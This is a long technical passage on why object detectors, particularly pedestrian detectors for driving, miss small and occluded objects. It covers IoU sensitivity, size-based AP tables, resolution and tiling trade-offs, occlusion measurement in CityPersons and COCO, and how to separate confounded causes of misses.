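For the adult at 22 metres, whose original box is 62 pixels wide, a sideways error of 2 pixels gives an IoU of 0.94. When her box is only 4 pixels wide, the same error gives 0.33, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so she counts as missed. To reach 0.5, the error can be at most a third of the box's width, which is about 20 pixels for the original box and 1.3 for the small one. Some small objects counted as missed therefore do have a predicted box nearby.

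Nikouei and colleagues also blame training data, in which small objects are often scarce. COCO contains many small objects, so scarcity is unlikely to be the main reason for low scores on it. The missing labels for small objects, described in the previous section, may lower scores more.

### Separating pixel count from blur and contrast

Small pedestrians are often blurred or badly exposed as well, so a higher miss rate for them doesn't prove that the lack of pixels causes the misses. Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, tried to separate these causes. They studied Checkerboards, then one of the best pedestrian detectors, on 4,024 test frames from a video filmed in Los Angeles. Checkerboards, which predates modern detector designs, applies fixed filters to colours and edges, then classifies the results with a large set of decision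 trees.

Zhang and colleagues set the confidence threshold to give one false positive per ten images, at which the detector missed 148 pedestrians. They sorted each miss by eye into a single group according to its apparent cause. The groups included small people, occluded people, people seen from the side, and cyclists. They suspected that the misses in the last two groups resulted from the training data, since most people in it walk along the pavement parallel to the car. Sorting by eye is useful for generating explanations, but a pedestrian who is both small and partly hidden can go into only one group.

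Zhang and colleagues measured blur automatically and calculated contrast from the difference between the brightest and darkest parts of each pedestrian's image patch. They then compared size, blur and contrast with the detector's scores. Low contrast and blur had no visible relation to low scores. The scores of real pedestrians and false detections overlapped to a similar extent at every level of blur and contrast, but for size, the overlap was concentrated among small boxes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the small number of pixels was the true source of difficulty.

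This is good evidence against blur and contrast as the main explanation for that detector, but it is still a correlation. The analysis covered only boxes that the detector had produced, so it left out pedestrians with no box. A stronger test would be to shrink sharp images of nearby pedestrians in steps and record the size at which the detector begins to miss them. This would hold the person, pose and lighting constant, and it would be easy to repeat with a current detector.

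However, people can still find pedestrians who cover few pixels. Zhang and colleagues asked people to mark pedestrians in the same frames, shown in random order so that they could not use motion. At about 95 per cent recall, the best detectors made ten times as many errors as the human annotators. The annotators also did better on every subset of the data at the usual IoU requirement, so the images contained information that the detectors of 2016 failed to use.

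### Scores by size in current detectors

Detectors have improved greatly since then. The table compares their AP on COCO's validation images by object size. The Faster R-CNN scores come from *DINO* (2022), which used Faster R-CNN as a baseline for a DETR-style detector. The DEIMv2 scores come from *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), and the rest come from *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025).

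| Detector | Small | Medium | Large | Large minus small | Small as share of large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, short training | 22.4 | 41.1 | 49.1 | 26.7 | 46% |
| YOLO11, extra large | 31.5 | 56.6 | 68.7 | 37.2 | 46% |
| DEIMv2, extra large | 39.2 | 62.9 | 75.9 | 36.7 | 52% |
| RF-DETR, 2XL | 43.2 | 64.9 | 76.2 | 33.0 | 57% |
| RF-DETR, Max | 47.5 | 66.1 | 76.0 | 28.5 | 63% |

The score for small objects has nearly doubled, but the gap in points between small and large objects is wider in all four newer detectors than in Faster R-CNN. The relative gap has narrowed somewhat. The better-tuned Faster R-CNN that Carion and colleagues tested scored half as much on small objects as on large ones, while RF-DETR 2XL scores 57 per cent as much and the largest GTR model from 2026 scores 55 per cent as much. RF-DETR Max does better but takes almost six times as long per image as RF-DETR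 2XL.

The gap also appears outside COCO. RF-DETR 2XL scored an average of 38.7 on small objects and 71.6 on large ones across the 100 varied datasets of another benchmark.

General improvements to a detector sometimes do little for small objects. Huang and colleagues built DEIMv2 by giving an existing detector, DEIM, a new feature network that had learned from a very large image collection. The extra-large versions of the two detectors need almost the same computation, but DEIMv2 raised AP from 74.2 to 75.9 on large objects and only from 38.8 to 39.2 on small ones. In the medium version, AP on small objects fell from 35.3 to 34.2. Huang and colleagues think that the new features capture the overall content of a scene well but represent fine detail poorly. By contrast, the changes that *DINO* made to DETR raised AP more on small objects (7.2 points) than overall (5.6 points) after 12 rounds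 of training.

The way a detector is deployed can also lower its accuracy on small objects. Huang and colleagues list scores of 37.7 on small objects and 70.2 on large ones for the extra-large YOLO11. Robinson and colleagues, who ran it in the compressed form that engineers use for speed, measured 31.5 and 68.7. They couldn't reproduce the published YOLO results and suspected a difference in how non-maximum suppression treats the classes. Lower numerical precision reduced the scores further. The exact cause is uncertain, but the loss was 6.2 points on small objects and 1.5 on large ones. Evaluators should therefore test the version that will run in the car.

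The gap is even larger on road scenes. Bernotas trained each detector on 60,000 BDD100K images and tested it on 10,000 others. RT-DETR scored 12.8 on small objects, 34.1 on medium ones and 52.4 on large ones. YOLOv8 scored higher on large objects (54.6) but lower on small ones (10.3), and Faster R-CNN scored only 5.3 on small objects. These figures aren't comparable with those for COCO, partly because the detectors received the small objects at about half their original width. Bernotas also trained each detector only once, so small differences between detectors may be due to chance.

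None of these scores is a miss rate. COCO's AP also depends on how tightly the boxes fit, and a tight fit is harder to achieve for small objects, so the gap in AP may exaggerate the gap in misses. To assess a particular system, the evaluator should count its misses in each height range.

Each size range needs enough objects to estimate its miss rate precisely. If a detector misses 8 of 40 pedestrians between 20 and 30 pixels tall, the measured miss rate is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 10 to 35 per cent. With 80 misses among 400 pedestrians, the interval narrows to between 16 and 24 per cent. Pedestrians from consecutive video frames aren't independent examples, because the same person may appear in dozens of frames.

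### What higher resolution gains and costs

The most direct remedy is to give the detector a larger image. RF-DETR is unusually well suited to testing this. It divides the image into square patches, and its training varies both the image size and the patch size, so engineers can run one trained network at many settings. Robinson and colleagues compared inputs of 576 and 640 pixels and changed nothing else. The larger input, which has 23 per cent more pixels, raised AP on small objects from 34.8 to 35.9, on medium objects by 0.6 points and on large ones by 0.1. It also increased the time per image on an NVIDIA T4 graphics processor from 4.0 to 4.7 milliseconds, or about 18 per cent.

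A second comparison suggests why this works. Robinson and colleagues also raised the input from 560 to 640 pixels while enlarging the patches from 14 to 16 pixels, so the image was still divided into 40 by 40 patches. Each object covered more pixels, but the score on small objects did not improve (it went from 36.3 to 35.9). In this detector, extra pixels seem to help mainly when the network also divides the object into more patches.

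The published versions of RF-DETR show how far the approach can go:

| Version | Input width | Patches | Time per image | AP small | AP large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 384 | 24×24 | 2.3 ms | 25.2 | 70.0 |
| Small | 512 | 32×32 | 3.5 ms | 32.0 | 73.0 |
| Medium | 576 | 36×36 | 4.4 ms | 36.1 | 73.8 |
| Large | 704 | 44×44 | 6.8 ms | 39.0 | 73.9 |
| 2XL | 880 | 44×44 | 17.2 ms | 43.2 | 76.2 |
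| Max | 828 | 69×69 | 98.0 ms | 47.5 | 76.0 |

From Nano to Large, AP rose by 13.8 points on small objects and by 3.9 on large ones, while the time per image tripled. The versions differ in more than resolution, so resolution doesn't account for the whole gain. 2XL has the same number of patches as Large but a bigger feature network, and it scores 4.2 points higher on small objects. Max scores another 4.3 points higher than 2XL on small objects but no higher on large ones. It takes 98 milliseconds per image, so it can process only about ten images a second on this hardware.

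For the camera in the earlier example, processing the full 2,048-pixel width instead of 640 would restore the distant child from 7 pixels to 22, but the detector would have to process about ten times as many pixels. Computation grew roughly in line with the number of pixels in the test with 576 and 640 pixels, so a reasonable first guess is that it would also increase tenfold here.

### Tiling and information from other frames

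Tiling keeps the full resolution without a larger network input. The software cuts the image into overlapping pieces, runs the detector on each, and merges the boxes. Eight tiles of 640 by 640 pixels, in two rows of four, cover a 2,048 by 1,024 image. Processing them one after another at 4.7 milliseconds each takes about 38 milliseconds.

The tiles in this layout overlap by about 170 pixels horizontally and 256 vertically. Anyone whose box is smaller than the overlap in both directions appears whole in at least one tile. An adult closer than about 13 metres is taller than 256 pixels and may be split between tiles. A ninth run of the detector, on the shrunken full image, would cover these people and bring the total time to about 42 milliseconds. The merging step can also introduce errors, because it must remove duplicate boxes without deleting the box of a second person nearby. An engineer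 should therefore compare miss rates by height with and without tiling, at the same number of false positives per image.

Several video frames could provide information that no single frame contains, and Zhang and colleagues recommended using them, along with better use of the surroundings, to detect small pedestrians. In the earlier work they collected, however, the gains were modest and shrank as detectors improved. Optical flow, which measures movement between frames, lowered the average miss rate by 8 percentage points for a detector that started at 45 per cent, by 4 points for one that started at 35 per cent, and by 1 point for Checkerboards, which started at 19 per cent. Information about the surroundings lowered it by 5 points for the detector at 35 per cent and by almost nothing for Checkerboards. These averages do not separate small pedestrians from large ones, and all the detectors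 are old, so the benefit for a current detector could be quite different.

Waiting for more frames is of limited help, because consecutive frames show nearly the same few pixels against nearly the same background, so misses are probably correlated. If they were independent, a detector that missed a distant pedestrian in half of all frames would miss her in five consecutive frames only 3 per cent of the time. The pedestrian also grows slowly in the image as the car approaches. At 50 km/h, an adult who is 100 metres away and 34 pixels tall will be only 39 pixels tall one second later.

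## Measuring the effect of occlusion

A pedestrian behind a parked car may be tall in the image and still show the detector only her head and shoulders. Evaluators describe how much of an object they can see by its visible fraction:

$$v = \frac{\text{visible area}}{\text{full area}}$$

The visible fraction $v$ of a person is their visible area divided by their full area. If a car hides 40 per cent of a person, $v$ is 0.6. Annotators can measure the visible area in the image, but they have to estimate the full area because the image doesn't show all of it.

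### Estimating the visible fraction

CityPersons, a set of pedestrian labels for the Cityscapes street scenes, uses two boxes for each pedestrian. *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. An annotator draws a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, guessing the position of any hidden end. Software then builds the full box around this line, with a width of 0.41 times the height. A second box encloses only the visible part, and the visible fraction is the area of this box divided by the area of the full box.

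KITTI's annotators instead chose between fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded and unknown. This is quick, but it groups people with very different visible fractions together.

Masks measure an object's visible area more precisely than boxes do because they mark individual pixels. COCO's masks leave out the hidden part of an object, so Zhan, Xie and Zisserman (2022), in *A Tri-Layer Plugin to Improve Occluded Detection*, trained a network to predict it. For training, they pasted objects over others in COCO images and had the network fill in the covered parts. In a test on COCO, the completed masks had a mean IoU of about 0.82 with the reference masks.

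Gilroy and colleagues estimate how much of a pedestrian is hidden from which body points are visible. One network detects 17 points, such as shoulders, knees and eyes, and a mask from Mask R-CNN helps confirm which of them are visible. Each body part counts for a fixed share of the body: 9 per cent for the head, 18 for each half of the torso, 4.5 for each half of an arm and 9 for each half of a leg. A car that hides both legs hides 36 per cent of the person. On 200 images with artificial occluders, this method's estimates were closer than those from CityPersons' boxes to the fraction of pixels that remained visible. The test wasn't fully independent, because the pixel counts also came from Mask R-CNN.

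Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion for Free*, rendered 573 scenes in the driving simulator CARLA, each with and without the occluding objects. Dividing a pedestrian's pixel count with the occluding objects by the count without them gives the exact visible fraction instead of an estimate, but this works only for synthetic images.

### How boxes can mislead

Suppose a pedestrian 200 pixels tall faces the camera. Her full box in CityPersons is 82 by 200 pixels, and her body fills 8,000 of its 16,400 pixels. A lamp post in front of her hides 4,000 of those 8,000 pixels, but her arms still show on either side. The visible box is therefore as large as the full box, and her visible fraction is 1 even though half of her body is hidden.

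A man of the same height stands sideways with nothing in front of him, and his body is 50 pixels wide. His full box is still 82 pixels wide because the box's proportions are fixed, so his visible fraction is 50/82, or 0.61. The CityPersons benchmark would put the half-hidden woman in its least occluded group and the fully visible man in its most occluded one.

Such errors affect which people the benchmark scores, because its standard "reasonable" subset leaves out anyone with a visible fraction below 0.65. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) used masks to find clearly visible people whom the box-based rule had wrongly excluded, such as a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car.

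Datasets also set different thresholds for mild and heavy occlusion. A pedestrian who is 38 per cent hidden has "low" occlusion in EuroCity Persons, "partial" in the Multispectral Pedestrian Dataset and "heavy" in Caltech Pedestrian. Evaluators should therefore report the thresholds as numbers and not assume that groups with the same name are comparable across datasets.

### Scenery, crowds and the edge of the image

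A pedestrian behind a hedge and a pedestrian behind another pedestrian may have the same visible fraction but cause different problems for a detector. Feifel and colleagues separated such cases in the CityPersons validation images. They shortlisted people whose own pixels filled less than 60 per cent of their full box, then used segmentation masks to see what else the box contained. They called the occlusion environmental if the rest was mostly scenery, such as cars, plants or traffic signs, and crowd occlusion if other people took up much of the box.

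The researchers judged 1,617 of the 2,549 people clearly visible. Other people occluded 438, scenery occluded 364, and both occluded 130. The researchers set the limits between these groups by trial, so the counts are approximate, but they suggest that crowds cause at least as much occlusion as scenery in these city streets.

Feifel and colleagues counted truncation as environmental occlusion, but separating the two is better for diagnosis. A truncated pedestrian has no occluder whose appearance could confuse the detector, and a wider lens or a second camera could bring the rest of the body into view. The scoring rule also matters more for truncation, because the detector has to guess where the body ends if the label extends beyond the image. Feifel and colleagues avoided this by trimming both the labels and the predicted boxes to the image boundary.

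### From hidden body parts to a missed object

Occlusion reduces the visible evidence of an object. In the first section's example, a pedestrian 200 pixels tall covered 25 rows of cells in the feature map. If a car hides the lower 60 per cent of her, only ten rows still show her. Occlusion also makes the task harder for a detector that predicts each pedestrian from the centre of the full body, because that centre now lies on the car.

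The occluder also adds misleading evidence. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN cuts out the features inside each candidate box and classifies them together. If a car fills most of a pedestrian's box, most of those features describe the car. Zhan and colleagues designed an add-on for two-stage detectors that predicts separate masks for the object, anything in front of it, and anything behind it. The detector then uses the object's mask to give less weight to features from the other two, and adjusts the box. Zhan and colleagues report that this improved detection even when they retrained only the detector's final stage.

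In a crowd, a detector can find the person at the back and then discard her box during suppression. In the first section's example of two overlapping pedestrians, suppression with a limit of 0.5 kept only the higher-scoring box. The discarded box will often belong to the person at the back. If the detector had learned to box only visible parts, her box would be the 20-pixel strip beside the front person, and both boxes would be kept because they would barely overlap.

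This failure mostly affects tight groups. For equal boxes side by side, the IoU exceeds 0.5 only if the front box covers more than two-thirds of the rear one. The person at the back is also less likely to be suppressed if she is farther away, because she looks smaller. Even if her box lies entirely inside the front person's, their IoU equals the square of the ratio of their heights in the image, so it falls below 0.5 once she appears less than 71 per cent as tall. For two people of equal real height, with the nearer one 10 metres from the camera, this happens when the other is more than about 14 metres from it. These limits assume accurate boxes. If the detector places the rear box too close to the person in front, suppression can delete it in looser groups too.

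Occlusion by scenery does not cause this type of miss in detectors that suppress boxes separately for each class, because a car's box cannot suppress a pedestrian's. Raising the overlap threshold for suppression would help detect some of the missed people in crowds, but it would also leave more duplicate boxes.

### Miss rates by level of occlusion

Feifel and colleagues collected published results on CityPersons for pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall. Each score in the table is a log-average miss rate, which is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine confidence thresholds. These thresholds give between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image.

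| Detector | At least 65% visible | At least 90% visible | 65–90% visible | Less than 65% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP (2019) | 11.0% | 7.3% | 10.4% | 49.3% |
| APD (2020) | 8.8% | 5.8% | 8.3% | 46.6% |
| BGCNet (2020) | 8.8% | 6.1% | 8.0% | 43.9% |
| F2DNet (2022) | 8.7% | – | – | 32.6% |

For the first three detectors, mild occlusion raises the miss rate by about two or three percentage points, while heavy occlusion raises it to roughly seven or eight times the rate for people who are almost fully visible. The exact increase is uncertain, partly because sources define heavy occlusion differently. Feifel and colleagues include everyone more than 35 per cent hidden, but Gilroy and colleagues describe a group that excludes anyone more than 75 per cent hidden. Onyenweaku and colleagues found a similar pattern on KITTI with a newer detector, YOLOv8, which missed 27 per cent of largely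 occluded pedestrians and 3 per cent of fully visible ones.

Occlusion can have a large effect on the detection of heavily occluded people but little effect on a detector's overall score, because the score also depends on how many such people the dataset contains. A 2012 study by Hoiem and colleagues found that occlusion had little overall impact.

Occluded people also tend to be farther away. In the KITTI images that Onyenweaku and colleagues used, the average distance was 16.9 metres for occluded pedestrians and 13.2 metres for visible ones. A person appears 22 per cent shorter at 16.9 metres than at 13.2 metres, so some of the extra misses may be due to size.

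Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) built a test set of 820 people in 724 images for *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*. The people range from fully visible to 99 per cent hidden, with at least 55 in each ten-percentage-point range of occlusion. Some of the occlusion is natural, and the researchers added the rest by placing objects over photographs of whole bodies. They estimated visibility with the body-joint method and checked difficult cases by hand.

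In tests of seven detectors trained on COCO, the number of people found generally began to fall markedly once more than half of the body was hidden. RetinaNet's decline began at about 30 per cent occlusion. CenterNet, which looks for the centres of objects, had the highest average precision up to 80 per cent occlusion, and Mask R-CNN had the highest beyond that.

SSD and SSDlite, two fast one-stage detectors, found the most people at high levels of occlusion, but they produced around 100 times as many false positives as Faster R-CNN. In one image, SSD produced 84 boxes, and the correct one had a confidence of 22 per cent. Faster R-CNN produced four boxes, with 88 per cent confidence in the correct one. With a confidence threshold of 30 per cent, SSD would have missed the person. To compare detectors fairly under occlusion, the evaluator has to set each one to the same number of false positives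 per image.

### Occluded objects in everyday photographs

Zhan and colleagues used COCO's validation images to create two tests that cover more than pedestrians. Separated COCO contains 3,522 objects whose visible parts form two or more disconnected pieces, such as a car behind several horses. Occluded COCO contains 5,550 partly hidden objects whose visible area is a single piece. Together, the two sets contain about a quarter of the objects labelled in those images.

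Software built Occluded COCO by comparing neighbouring objects. If object A's completed mask extended over more of object B's visible part than B's completed mask did over A's, A was probably behind B. A second network estimated distances in the image, and the software accepted the pair only if A was also farther away. This makes the labels more reliable but limits them to pairs in which both objects belong to COCO's 80 classes. A person behind a garden wall is therefore left out, unless the wall splits her into separate pieces, which puts her in the other test.

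Both tests measure recall, and they count an object as found only if a detection has a confidence above 0.3 and its mask has an IoU above 0.75 with the true mask. This IoU threshold is strict for an object that is split into pieces. If a tree divides a car into two parts with 60 and 40 per cent of its visible pixels, a detector that marks only the larger part reaches an IoU of 0.6. The test counts the car as missed, although a driver-assistance system would still have detected it. For a safety assessment, the evaluator should also calculate recall at a lower IoU threshold, to separate undetected objects from incomplete masks.

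### Hidden joints and body position

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) examined whether detection depends on which part of a pedestrian is hidden. They used 34,720 street images from 31 European cities, taken from a version of EuroCity Persons that labels 17 body joints and records whether each is visible. The labels cover 194,909 pedestrians more than 60 pixels tall.

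The researchers tested five pedestrian detectors trained on CityPersons and three versions of YOLOv12, two trained only on COCO and one trained further on CityPersons. A detection needed an IoU of at least 0.5 to count. For each joint, they compared the miss rate when it was hidden with the rate when it was visible. They also used the joint positions and the recorded body angles to compare postures and directions.

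With almost 195,000 pedestrians, even trivial differences are statistically significant. If a detector misses about 22 per cent of people, a gap of roughly half a percentage point between two large groups would pass a test at the 1 per cent level. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also reported Cohen's $h$, a measure of effect size that does not grow with the number of people. For miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, it is

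$$h = 2\left|\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - \arcsin\sqrt{p_2}\right|$$

By the usual rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The table shows averages over the eight detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.25, with left and right joints combined.

| Group missed more often | Compared with | Extra misses (percentage points) | Cohen's $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee hidden | Knee visible | 23 | 0.55 |
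| Ankle hidden | Ankle visible | 23 | 0.55 |
| Hip hidden | Hip visible | 18 | 0.44 |
| Elbow hidden | Elbow visible | 13 | 0.32 |
| Shoulder hidden | Shoulder visible | 13 | 0.30 |
| Wrist hidden | Wrist visible | 11 | 0.28 |
| Ear hidden | Ear visible | 6 | 0.14 |
| Eye hidden | Eye visible | 4 | 0.11 |
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or bent | 7 | 0.16 |
| Elbows straight | An elbow bent | 5 | 0.12 |
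| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6 | 0.15 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3 | 0.07 |

All these differences were statistically significant, but on average only those for hidden joints below the head reached even a small effect size. Small effects can still matter on the road because people seen from the side are often crossing in front of the car, and people with their legs together may be waiting at the kerb.

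The gap varied widely between detectors. For a hidden left ankle, it was 6.4 points for Cascade R-CNN and 32.9 points for the largest YOLOv12. Combined with the values of $h$, these gaps imply that Cascade R-CNN missed about 3 per cent of people whose ankle was visible and 10 per cent of those whose ankle was hidden. The corresponding rates for YOLOv12 were about 7 and 40 per cent. However, the study compared detectors at the same confidence threshold, not at equal numbers of false positives, so part of Cascade R-CNN's advantage may come from producing more boxes.

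Repeating the analysis with people over 110 pixels tall changed the average gaps for posture and direction by at most 1.4 points, and the pattern for hidden joints held, so size doesn't explain the results.

The evidence that legs matter more for detection than heads is weaker. A car that hides someone's ankles often hides their knees too, so the figure for ankles includes the effect of hiding other body parts. The study also counted a joint as hidden if the person's own body blocked it, so someone walking away from the camera had hidden eyes even if the rest of their body was in full view. The detectors found people seen from behind most reliably, which would make hidden eyes look less harmful than a hidden head really is.

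Gilroy and colleagues tested whether detectors depend on seeing a person's head by separating the 568 people in their benchmark whose heads were visible from the 252 whose heads were not. In both groups, Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet performed worse as occlusion increased. This suggests that the detectors did not depend on seeing a head, but a stronger test would cover equal areas of the head, torso and legs in the same photographs.

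Differences in labelling may have inflated some of the leg results. COCO's boxes cover only the visible part of an object, while EuroCity Persons' annotators estimate a pedestrian's full extent. A detector trained only on COCO might therefore draw a good box around the visible upper body and still fall short of the required IoU with the full-body label. Further training on CityPersons, which also uses full boxes, reduced the small YOLOv12's gap for a hidden left ankle from 33 to 21 points. But two of the detectors trained on CityPersons, MGAN and ALFNet, had gaps of 32 and 29 points, so the box convention can't fully explain the results.

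### Comparing people and networks

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because an occluded object gives any observer less information. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) used human performance to estimate how much of the loss better networks could avoid. The experiment tested classification, not detection. Each image was cropped around one object, and the task was to name its class from a list of 23 without having to locate the object.

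Kassaw and colleagues had twenty people each classify 200 images from a set of 552 that left out small and blurry objects. They excluded the two people who performed unusually badly. When training the networks on their dataset, they used only unoccluded images.

| | Unoccluded | Up to 50% hidden | More than 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin, a transformer | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
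| ResNeXt-50, a convolutional network | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| CompositionalNet, designed for occlusion | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

Swin, the best network, was 2.5 points behind people at the middle occlusion level and 2.8 points behind at the highest. With 184 images per level, these gaps are about five images each and could easily change with a different sample. CompositionalNet did worst, even though it was designed to handle occlusion. Across the networks, accuracy on unoccluded images predicted accuracy on occluded ones well.

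The shape of the occluder made a larger difference. Kassaw and colleagues covered objects with solid grey boxes, grids or slanted lines, and five new participants classified a sample of the images. When boxes hid much of the object, Swin performed almost as well as people, but it fell much further behind with grids and lines, which break up objects in a similar way to fences and foliage.

In another test, Kassaw and colleagues kept the hidden area constant and varied the size of the squares that covered it. Squares up to 4 pixels wide hurt Swin more, relative to people, than squares of 8 or 16 pixels did. Swin begins by dividing the image into patches, typically 4 by 4 pixels. If 16-pixel squares aligned with the patches hide half of an object, half of its patches remain clear. If single-pixel squares hide the same area, every patch mixes object and occluder. They suggest that this mixing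 explains the drop. They support the idea with attention maps from a related transformer, but they did not test it by changing the patch size.

They also checked whether artificial occluders can replace real ones in testing. The 14 combinations of network and training method ranked in a similar order with both kinds, but their accuracy could be very different. With more than half of the object hidden, DeiT, another transformer, classified 57 per cent of objects correctly behind real occluders, 79 per cent behind boxes of random noise and 36 per cent behind zebra-striped boxes. Artificial occlusion can therefore help an engineer choose between networks, but it is a poor way to estimate the miss rate on a real street.

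### Partial and full occlusion

Detectors can still improve on partly hidden objects. On CityPersons, the log-average miss rate for heavily occluded people fell from 49.3 per cent with CSP to 32.6 per cent with F2DNet, while the rate on the standard subset fell from 11.0 to 8.7 per cent.

Training on images with artificially hidden areas sometimes helps. Onyenweaku and colleagues tried this with YOLOv8, and the best method they tested on KITTI raised average precision on the hardest cases by 4.1 points. On CityPersons, hiding random patches lowered it by 0.4 points. Giving the detector estimated distances also reduced accuracy on KITTI. The estimates came from the same image, so they contained no information about what was behind the occluder.

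An image-based detector cannot detect a completely hidden object, because the camera image contains no pixels of it. A van 5 metres long hides a pedestrian walking behind it at 1.5 metres per second for about 3.3 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 46 metres in that time. If the detector found the pedestrian before she disappeared, tracking software can predict where she will emerge. Otherwise, the car has to slow down in case someone is there, or receive a warning from a sensor with a different view.

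Evaluators should exclude fully hidden people from the detector's miss rate but include them when assessing the whole car. Labels made from single images are poorly suited to assessing the car, because annotators can't see fully hidden people either. Caltech Pedestrian, whose images come from video, treats anyone more than 80 per cent hidden as fully occluded. This category is too broad for measuring what a detector could have seen, since up to a fifth of the person may still be visible. A simulator can identify exactly which people have no visible pixels, and in real video an annotator can mark the frames from when a pedestrian disappears until she reappears.

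## Ranking the causes and telling them apart

Comparing the miss rates of small and occluded objects does not show an engineer which cause to fix first. Distant objects are small in the image and often occluded too, so some misses that seem to come from occlusion may be caused by distance.

### Rate, share and saving

A subgroup's miss rate is the percentage of its objects that the detector misses. Its share of misses is the percentage of all missed objects that belong to it. The saving is the percentage of all misses that would disappear if a cause had no effect. People often confuse these figures.

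The invented results below show how far apart they can be.

| Group | Objects | Miss rate | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, visible | 800 | 2% | 16 |
| Near, occluded | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Far, visible | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Far, occluded | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| **All** | **1,400** | **21%** | **296** |

Of the 296 missed objects, 260 (88 per cent) are far away and 200 (68 per cent) are occluded. These counts include 180 objects that are both.

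To remove the effect of occlusion, the evaluator gives each occluded group the miss rate of visible objects at the same distance. Misses fall from 20 to 2 among near occluded objects and from 180 to 120 among far ones, a reduction of 78, or 26 per cent of all misses. To remove the effect of distance instead, the evaluator gives each far group the miss rate of near objects with the same visibility. This reduces misses from 80 to 4 among far visible objects and from 180 to 60 among far occluded ones, a reduction of 196, or 66 per cent.

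In general, if group $i$ has $n_i$ objects and a miss rate of $m_i$, and the rate would be $m_i^0$ without the cause, the saving is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i n_i (m_i - m_i^0)}{\sum_i n_i m_i}$$

Occlusion is present in 68 per cent of the misses, but removing its effect would prevent only 26 per cent. Most of the distant occluded objects that the detector misses would be hard to detect at that distance even in full view.

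The number of misses prevented also depends on which objects matter. If a car only has to react to near objects, there are 36 relevant misses, and removing the effect of occlusion would prevent 18 of them. Distance has no role in that calculation, so occlusion becomes the more important cause.

The number of misses that removing a cause would prevent is only a guide to what is worth fixing, because few remedies remove a cause completely. Suppose higher input resolution would eliminate a quarter of the effect of distance, and better training two-thirds of the effect of occlusion. The higher resolution would prevent 49 misses and the training 52, so the training would be slightly more useful even though distance has the larger effect.

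### When small objects are also occluded

In the invented results, the detector misses 50 per cent of occluded objects and 9.6 per cent of visible ones, a gap of about 40 percentage points. The gap is 18 points among near objects and 20 among far ones. The overall gap is twice as large because three-quarters of the occluded objects are far away, compared with a fifth of the visible ones. This is confounding, in which a second cause that occurs together with the first distorts the comparison. The gap between far and near objects shrinks less, from 48 points overall to between 38 and 40 when occluded and visible objects are compared separately.

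Confounding also distorts the estimated reduction in misses. If the evaluator ignored distance and applied the visible objects' overall miss rate of 9.6 per cent to all 400 occluded objects, the calculation would predict a 55 per cent reduction, about twice the correct figure.

To hold size constant, the evaluator has to use a measure that occlusion doesn't change, such as distance or estimated full height. If the labels cover only the visible part of each object, some of the effect of occlusion appears as an effect of size.

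### What Hoiem and colleagues measured

Zimmermann and colleagues cite *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (2012), by Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, for the importance of size and occlusion. Hoiem and colleagues analysed two detector designs that were among the best of their time, neither of them a neural network. The first, by Felzenszwalb and colleagues, compares image regions with a template for the whole object and movable templates for its parts. The second, by Vedaldi and colleagues, passes candidate regions through three increasingly complex classifiers that use edges and textures.

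The researchers tested the detectors on Pascal VOC 2007. One researcher added labels for seven of the dataset's 20 classes: aeroplanes, bicycles, birds, boats, cats, chairs and dining tables. The labels recorded four levels of occlusion, which parts of the object were visible, and which sides faced the camera. The researchers also ranked the objects in each class by the area of their bounding boxes and divided them into five size groups, from the smallest 10 per cent to the largest 10 per cent.

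Ordinary average precision does not allow a fair comparison between these groups, because it depends on how many objects each group contains. Suppose a detector finds half of the objects in a group and produces 100 false detections. If the group has 1,000 objects, precision is 500/600, or 0.83. If it has 100 objects, precision is 50/150, or 0.33, even though the detector still finds half of them.

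Hoiem and colleagues therefore replaced the actual number of objects with a constant $N$. If $R(c)$ is the recall at confidence threshold $c$ and $F(c)$ is the number of false detections, normalised precision is

$$P_N(c) = \frac{R(c) \cdot N}{R(c) \cdot N + F(c)}$$

They set $N$ to 742.8, which is 15 per cent of the number of test images and close to the average number of objects per class. Both groups in the example then have a normalised precision of 0.79. A group's score is the average of this precision over its labelled objects, with each undetected object counted as zero.

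For each property, Hoiem and colleagues took the best- and worst-scoring groups in each class and averaged their scores over the seven classes. The detector's sensitivity to the property is the difference between these two averages. The property's impact is the difference between the best groups' average and the score for all objects, which is how much the overall score could rise if the detector handled every object as well as those in the best group. The table gives the results for the newer of two versions of the template-based detector, which scored 0.277 overall. The last column gives the impact for the texture-based detector, which scored 0.302.

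| Property | Worst group | Best group | Sensitivity | Impact | Impact, texture-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.060 | 0.445 | 0.385 | 0.168 | 0.186 |
| Aspect ratio | 0.121 | 0.435 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.104 |
| Visible parts | 0.082 | 0.362 | 0.280 | 0.085 | 0.080 |
| Viewpoint | 0.110 | 0.375 | 0.265 | 0.098 | 0.071 |
| Occlusion | 0.103 | 0.323 | 0.220 | 0.046 | 0.054 |
| Truncation | 0.201 | 0.323 | 0.122 | 0.046 | 0.059 |

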